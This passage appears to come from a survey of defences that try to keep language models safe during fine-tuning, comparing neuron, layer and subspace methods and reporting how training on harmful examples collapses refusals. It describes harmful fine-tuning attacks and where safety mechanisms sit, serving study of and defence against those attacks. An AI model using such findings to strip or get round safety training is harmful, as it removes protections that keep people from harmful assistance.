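Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They suspected that such training damages safety by changing "foundation neurons", which handle queries of every kind, and that some of these are also safety neurons. Their second method, RSN-Tune, therefore applies the extra safety training only to safety neurons that aren't foundation neurons. The provider finds the foundation neurons by running the same procedure on Wikipedia text.

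| Harmful score | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before maths fine-tuning | 0 | 36 |
| After, with no defence | 41 | 79 |
| After, with SN-Tune beforehand | 38 | 72 |
| After, with RSN-Tune beforehand | 26 | 41 |

The two groups' findings are compatible. Switching off the safety neurons shows that the model's current refusals depend on them, and training those neurons can strengthen the refusals. Preserving refusals by freezing the neurons is harder, because training still changes all the other weights, and those can learn to produce an answer whatever the safety neurons contribute. SN-Tune's results show the difference, since most of its protection disappeared after maths training. RSN-Tune did better, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to storing the safety training where maths training interferes less. A quarter of harmful requests still succeeded on Llama-2 with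 RSN-Tune, and the researchers say there were too few non-overlapping neurons to do more.

New pathways could also form in the layers above SPPFT's frozen band, although SPPFT kept models safer than freezing scattered neurons did.

Estimates of the number of safety neurons also vary. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* compares activations, then patches them to test their effect, and estimates that about 5% of neurons are safety neurons. The figure evidently depends on the unit counted and the search method, so none of these numbers is an absolute measure of a safety mechanism's size.

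### Projecting the update

A subspace method looks for directions in the space of possible weight changes, which can involve every weight in a layer at once. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, obtain these directions by subtracting the base model's weights from the aligned model's. For each layer,

V = W(aligned) − W(base)

C = V Vᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. After ordinary LoRA training has produced an update ΔW, the method compares ΔW with CΔW. If their cosine similarity is below a threshold τ, it replaces the update in that layer:

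ΔW ← CΔW

Layers above the threshold keep their original update. The provider needs the base and aligned weights but no safety data and no further training.

Hsu and colleagues derive C as a quick substitute for the exact projection V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which took about 250 times as long to compute. If V were square and of full rank, the exact formula would give the identity matrix and remove nothing. C is not strictly a projection, and it gives more weight to the directions that alignment training changed most. It also changes the size of the update, so part of Safe LoRA's effect could come from making the update smaller.

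The best-known result comes from fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. Ordinary LoRA raised the attack success rate to 95.76%, and Safe LoRA, applied to every layer, brought it back to the original model's rate of 3.03%. This is less impressive than it looks because the dataset contained nothing worth learning, and discarding the whole update would have given the same figure.

The better test mixed 100 harmful examples with 1,000 dialogue summaries. Ordinary LoRA improved the model's summary score from 34% to 50.7%, but attacks then succeeded 45.5% of the time. Safe LoRA reduced that to 8.8% and kept the summary score at 49.8%, while changing the update in only about 11% of the layers. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it had to change about 35% of the layers, and the attack success rate fell from 20.6% to 10.3%. Mixing safety examples into the data instead lowered the rate slightly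 further, to 8.5%. But after fine-tuning Llama-2 on the much larger Alpaca dataset, attacks succeeded 80% of the time with the mixed-in examples and 6.7% of the time with Safe LoRA.

Safe LoRA is still used as a test case. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) chose it partly because it is simple and takes little compute. That paper's description also points to a weakness in the method. V contains all of the alignment training, not only the part about safety, so calling the result a safety subspace is an assumption that still needs evidence.

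### Whether safety has its own directions

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. They took the strongest directions in the difference between the aligned and base models. To separate safety from the rest of alignment, they also trained base models on safety examples alone and took the strongest directions in the resulting change.

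They first fine-tuned models on maths problems and, separately, on harmful examples, then kept only the part of each update that lay along the strongest directions. This made the maths-trained models better at maths, and the harm-trained models more harmful, than keeping the same amount of the update along random directions. The strongest directions had a large effect on behaviour with both kinds of training data.

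Next they fine-tuned models on a mixture with 20% harmful data and tried to filter out the harm, but filtering also reduced the gain in maths. On Qwen2.5-3B, the mixture raised maths accuracy from 0.61 to 0.73 and the harm score, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.47 to 1.99. A filter that kept half the directions lowered these to 0.65 and 1.69, removing two thirds of the maths gain and slightly more than half of the added harm. Projecting single layers did not separate harm from maths ability either. This weakens the case for combining subspaces with safety layers, although the experiment did not test freezing layers.

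It remained possible that safety had its own directions somewhere else. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore measured how much the main directions of different updates overlapped, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 identical. If Q₁ and Q₂ hold the main directions of two updates, k₁ and k₂ in number, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

Harmful training overlapped most with maths training. If there were a safety subspace, harmful training should have overlapped most with the reversal of alignment, since both undo safety. In the models trained only on safety, the largest overlap was between maths and safety training.

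Their last experiment applied the same measure to hidden states, using 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets. The hidden states for two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for maths prompts. From all their experiments, they concluded that safety and general ability share directions, and that safety is not linearly separable.

The evidence from weights supports the first conclusion well, but the second goes too far for hidden states. Two groups of points can spread along the same directions and still lie on opposite sides of a dividing plane. Wei and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single attention heads (the parts of a layer that draw information from earlier tokens), and more than half of the classifiers could tell harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Shared directions are therefore compatible with that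 result and with the gap that Li and colleagues found between normal and malicious questions.

Defenders of subspace methods can also reply that a direction doesn't have to belong to safety alone to be useful. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) repaired models after harmful fine-tuning with a correction limited to 20 dimensions per weight matrix, and reports that safety returned to its earlier level without a loss of usefulness. This is evidence that a small correction can be enough, even if other abilities use the same dimensions. Safe LoRA's result on dialogue summaries also supports this reply, since the method leaves most layers unchanged and Ponkshe and colleagues did not test its rule for choosing them. They themselves accept that high-impact directions could guide safe fine-tuning if appropriately constrained.

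Another approach is to look for better directions despite the entanglement. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) use sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a hidden state as a much longer list of features, few of them active at once. They select the features that differ most between safe and unsafe answers and start LoRA training from the matching directions. Gemma-2-9B reached a safety rate of 99.6%, 7.4 points above full fine-tuning. The experiment added safety to a model but did not test whether those directions would preserve safety when a user later fine-tuned the model on something else.

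### Requirements and assumptions compared

The table compares what each method requires and assumes, because the scores above are not a ranking. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that researchers usually test defences in isolation and report one headline number.

| Method | When it acts | What the defender must have | Assumption about where safety sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Before | Safety examples and control of the safety training | None |
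| SN-Tune | Before | Model weights, harmful queries and examples of refusal | In a small set of neurons |
| RSN-Tune | Before | The same, plus general text to find foundation neurons | In neurons that partly overlap with those for general ability |
| SPPFT | During | Control of fine-tuning and a prior search for the band | In a few adjacent middle layers |
| Freezing safety neurons | During | Control of fine-tuning and a safety score for each weight | In scattered weights |
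| Lisa | During | Control of fine-tuning and safety examples for every job | None |
| Safe LoRA | After | Base and aligned weights, and the finished update | In directions given by the aligned-minus-base difference |

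## What other researchers found when they tested the layer claim

Of the defences compared above, SPPFT makes the most specific assumption about where in a model safety is located, so its assumption is the easiest to test. If Shen Li and colleagues are right, other methods should identify the same middle layers, base models should be unable to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and freezing those layers should protect a model better than freezing others.

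### Other ways of finding the layers

The closest repetitions of the original search scale one layer at a time instead of a whole range. To build LARF, their filter for training data, Li and colleagues made each layer's weights 10% or 20% larger or smaller and counted over-rejections, as in the original search. They scored each layer ℓ by

κ(ℓ) = max over α of [c⁺(ℓ, α) − c⁻(ℓ, α)] / α

where c⁺ and c⁻ are the numbers of refusals with the layer's weights multiplied by 1 + α and 1 − α. The highest score went to layer 13 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and to layer 18 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Layer 13 is just above the published Llama-3 band of 6–12. But the scan started at layer 11, because the researchers took it from the Safety Layers work that earlier layers lack safety awareness. It could not have found most of the band.

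The layer they found was somewhat useful for cleaning data. They used its hidden states to choose 2,000 of 10,000 coding examples to remove before fine-tuning Llama-3. Afterwards, 22% of the model's answers to harmful prompts got the worst harm score, compared with 28% when they removed examples at random. With medical and maths data, the difference was less than one percentage point.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, applied the same formula to all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The five largest effects were at layers 13, 12, 10, 8 and 15, which overlaps well with the Llama-3 band. However, strengthening layer 13, 10 or 15 produced more refusals, while strengthening layer 12 or 8 produced fewer. The neighbouring layers 13 and 12 scored +200 and −185. A band that looks protective when scaled as a whole may therefore include layers that reduce refusal.

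Zhang and colleagues used these scores to repair models after fine-tuning on partly harmful data. They trained a small set of added weights on the highest- and lowest-scoring layers, and switched them on only for queries that resembled harmful ones. On Llama-3.1, this cut the average share of unsafe answers from 11.54% to 0.08%. The choice of layers made little difference on Mistral-7B, where the share was 49.4% without repair, 0.1% after repairing the two selected layers and 0.2% after repairing other layers. On Qwen2.5, the share was 0.2% after repairing the selected layers and 0.9% after repairing others.

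Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training and counted how many refusals this restored. They used one pair of models built on Qwen and another on Llama-3.1-8B. In the Qwen pair, copying the attention weights restored 8 of 100 refusals. Copying the MLP weights, which process each token separately after attention has gathered information from the others, restored 61. They then copied MLP weights in blocks of four layers, at each step adding the block that restored the most refusals. Layers 8–11 were the first block added in all six searches.

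Layers 8–11 seem to matter more than any other single block, but most of the refusals depend on several blocks together. In two of the six searches, layers 8–11 only tied with other blocks, and the researchers broke the tie by counting safe answers that were not refusals. On the 100-prompt test, layers 8–11 alone restored 13 refusals, and layers 20–23 restored 11. When the researchers copied whole layers in the Qwen pair, the upper half of the network restored 44 refusals and the lower half 24. In the Llama pair, the lower half did better on two of three benchmarks and tied on the third.

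Other methods identify different layers. In their 2024 work on layer-specific editing, Wei Zhao and colleagues also identified "safety layers", but they used pruning, which tests what a model loses when a layer is removed. Shen Li and colleagues say the two groups' ranges for Llama-2 differ entirely. Zhang and colleagues also compared their ranking with three other measures on the same Llama-3.1 model. Their top five layers included two of the top five from Panacea, a defence that adds a learned disturbance to the weights, and none from measures based on gradients or attention patterns. Their top ten shared four layers with Panacea's, four with the gradient measure's and two with the attention measure's, while two random sets of ten from 32 layers would share about three. The agreement on the middle layers therefore comes mainly from experiments that change weights and count refusals.

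### Recognising harm without safety training

Shen Li and colleagues found no gap between normal and malicious questions in base models, and concluded that safety training creates the ability to separate them. Lee and colleagues reached a different conclusion by training linear classifiers, called probes, on the hidden states. They took three base models and their aligned versions, gave them the same 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts in the same chat template, and trained a probe at each of four depths. They report the AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random benign one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

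The probes scored 0.907–0.944 on the base models and 0.946–0.976 on the aligned ones. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts scored 0.834–0.846, so wording explains much but not all of the result. At every depth, the aligned models scored 0.026 to 0.043 higher than their base versions. Lee and colleagues conclude that the separation comes from pre-training and that alignment adds only a little.

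Both findings can be correct, because a probe can detect a difference that an average angle hides. A simplified model shows how. Suppose that all hidden states share a large common part and vary randomly, with standard deviation σ, in each of *d* other directions. Suppose also that the averages for harmful and benign prompts are δ apart along one of these directions. A probe can learn to use that direction alone, and its AUROC is then

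Φ(δ / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The angle between two hidden states depends on all the directions at once. When angles are small, they are roughly proportional to distance, and the typical distances are

- σ√(2d) between two benign prompts
- √(2dσ² + δ²) between a benign prompt and a harmful one.

With *d* = 4,096, the size of Llama-3-8B's hidden states, and δ = 2σ, the AUROC is 0.92. But the average angle is only about 0.02% larger for mixed pairs than for benign ones, so the curves that Shen Li and colleagues plotted would show no gap. The exact figures mean little because real hidden states do not vary equally in all directions, but the mismatch between a high AUROC and no gap in the curves doesn't depend on them.

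The safest reading is that a base model already represents the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and that alignment makes this difference large enough to detect in the angle. This is weaker than the original claim but still an inference, since the two groups used different prompts and mostly different models. A probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. A base model does not reliably refuse, so safety training must at least connect the information to refusal.

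Fine-tuning on harmful data seems to damage this connection more than the information itself. Lee and colleagues applied the probes they had trained on aligned models, unchanged, to the same models after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. The probes could still rank the prompts, with AUROCs between 0.750 and 0.995 across six models, but in 49 of 72 cases they classified no more than 60% correctly with their original cutoff. Fine-tuning had shifted the scores of harmful and benign prompts together, so the cutoff was in the wrong place. The model's later layers might misread the shifted states in a similar way, but the experiment did not test this.

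The two Qwen models that Zhu and colleagues trained on harmless reasoning data show a similar split. A probe could still detect recognition of harm in the hidden states, but not the decision to refuse. Even so, the models left most harmful requests unfulfilled.

Zhu and colleagues also measured where fine-tuning changed the hidden states for harmful prompts more than those for harmless ones. The difference was largest in layers 20–26 of 36 in the smaller model and layers 15–19 of 28 in the larger. Relative to network depth, these layers come later than the published bands in the two Llama models and Phi-3. If middle layers detect harmful prompts and later layers determine whether the model refuses, freezing only the detection layers would still let fine-tuning change whether it refuses.

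### Freezing the band on harmless data

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), at KAIST and NAVER, found independent support for freezing in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* They trained Llama-2-7b-chat to handle images as well as text, and it became much less safe even though they had removed every training example that automatic filters had flagged as unsafe. They then repeated the training with different groups of layers frozen, including the published safety layers, 6–14. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer.

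| Frozen layers | Attack success, text | Attack success, images and text | Accuracy on image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| 0–5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 65.1% |
| 6–14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 65.2% |
| 15–31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 48.3% |

Freezing layers 6–14 was the only option that improved safety, and it did not reduce accuracy. Freezing layers 15–31 did not improve safety, even though that group has almost twice as many layers and the model learned the image tasks less well. The number of frozen layers therefore can't explain that result. Freezing layers 0–5 is a weaker comparison because it covers only six layers instead of nine.

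The hidden states in the upper layers had also changed the most during training. On harmful questions, their cosine similarity to the original model's hidden states fell to about 0.2, compared with about 0.5 in the safety layers. The layers whose hidden states changed the most were therefore not the best ones to freeze. Part of the change in the upper layers must have come from altered input from the layers below.

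Freezing the band gave only partial protection. The original Llama-2 had an attack success rate of 10.4% on text, and freezing prevented about a third of the increase from that level. Shen Li and colleagues reported preventing 86% in their own tests on normal data. The rate with nothing frozen is also uncertain, because Lee, Kim and colleagues report it as 54.4% in their main results, which would reduce the gain from freezing from 17 points to 13. On Vicuna, another model they tried, freezing lowered the rate from 58.7% to 47.6%.

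Freezing did very little against harmful prompts with images. The researchers suggest that the original model's safety alignment mostly covers text, which agrees with the later finding that Llama's safety layers hardly respond to harmful pictures. They preferred to average the weights of a safety-tuned model and a model tuned for conversation about images. This brought attack success below 1% on both kinds of prompt, with an accuracy of 61.6%.

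### Freezing the band on harmful data

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of SPPFT. They used the same four models as Shen Li and colleagues, froze the published band of layers in each, and fine-tuned the rest on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. As a control, they froze the same number of layers higher in the model. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each model refused, with ranges over three random seeds.

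| Model | Before | Nothing frozen | Published band frozen | Width-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 98–100% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 99–100% | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| gemma-2b-it | 93–97% | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 99–100% | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

Freezing the band left refusal rates close to zero in three models and below 20% in the fourth. Lee and colleagues could not clearly separate its effect from that of the control in any of them. Llama Guard, their second measure, gave similar results. With the band frozen, it rated at least 78% of answers from both Llamas and Phi-3 as unsafe. Only gemma showed a clear benefit on this measure, with 66–80% of answers rated unsafe, compared with 85–95% when nothing was frozen.

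They also tried freezing a wider range of layers, chosen by locating the damage themselves. They ran the original and fine-tuned models side by side and replaced one layer's output in the fine-tuned model with the original's. In Llama-3.1-8B, doing this at layer 12 restored almost no refusals, but doing it at layer 15 brought refusal back to 77–91%. They therefore froze layers 0–17 and repeated the fine-tuning, but refusal still fell to 0–1%. This time, replacing a layer's output made little difference until layer 27 or 28, so the damage had moved into the unfrozen layers.

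On five other models, a freeze up to the matching depth also left refusal near zero, but Llama Guard rated fewer answers unsafe with the freeze in all six models. The width-matched control had almost no such effect. In OLMo-2-13B, the unsafe share was 23–63% with the freeze and 89–95% without it. Many answers with the freeze contained no standard refusal phrase but gave no useful help either. One model, asked for lessons in online harassment, recommended respect and kindness. Across the six models, such answers rose from 7% to 30% of the total, and two thirds of them included a legal or ethical warning. The wider freeze therefore preserved some safety that a count of refusal phrases does not capture.

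After fine-tuning on only five harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B with the wider freeze still refused 91–96% of harmful prompts, compared with 0–5% with no freeze and 16–24% with the control. This protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by twenty-five. At twenty-five, OLMo-2-7B still refused 95–98%, while Tulu-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B kept only some of their refusals. On average, the freeze preserved refusals better than the control in all four models. This is good evidence that the position of the frozen layers matters, although the freeze covered a wide block of layers starting at the bottom of the network, not the narrow published bands.

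Damage can move between layers even when the fine-tuning data are harmless. Zhu and colleagues tried to preserve safety in their Qwen models by penalising changes along a direction that separates refusal from compliance. In the 7-billion-parameter model, applying the penalty to layers 15–19 cut the harmfulness rate from 25.3% to 11.3%. In the 3-billion-parameter model, applying it to layers 20–26 stopped the change there but did not restore safety, because the change persisted in other layers. Extending the penalty to layers 19–32 brought the rate back to its original 10%.

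### Why the results differ

Lee and colleagues attribute the contrast with the original results to the data, saying that Shen Li and colleagues evaluated SPPFT on backdoor or ordinary instruction data. But the conference version also tested mixtures with up to 20% malicious data, and the harmful rate was still much lower than with full fine-tuning. The presence of malicious data alone therefore can't explain the disagreement.

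The amount of harmful data might explain the difference. Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples, only some of them harmful, while freezing their wider range of layers. With five harmful examples, the model learned its task and still refused 74–92% of harmful prompts. With fifteen, it refused 8–14%. The other experiment found a benefit at 20% harmful data, but it froze different layers and used a different model and training method. The results are also closer than they seem. A rate of unsafe answers "much lower than full fine-tuning" can still be unsafe, and even with fifteen harmful examples, Lee and colleagues' freeze lowered that rate from 82–98% to 42–66%.

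Neither the choice of models nor the choice of measure can explain why the published bands failed, since Lee and colleagues tested the same four models and both measures showed severe damage. The learning rate is harder to rule out, because Lee and colleagues used only one for full fine-tuning, and freezing might help more at a lower rate. But Lee, Kim and colleagues found a benefit from freezing at the same nominal rate, so a high rate does not by itself make freezing useless.

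The Llama-2 results are the easiest to compare because both outside groups froze layers 6–14 of the same model. Freezing helped when the training data were harmless image tasks, but not when they were harmful requests with compliant answers. Training on the image tasks never rewards the model for complying with a harmful request, so any loss of safety is a side effect, and freezing the layers where part of it arises can limit it. Training on harmful data directly teaches the unfrozen layers to comply. The kind of data is therefore the most likely reason the results differ, though the image experiment lacks a width-matched control and doesn't report how much results varied between seeds.
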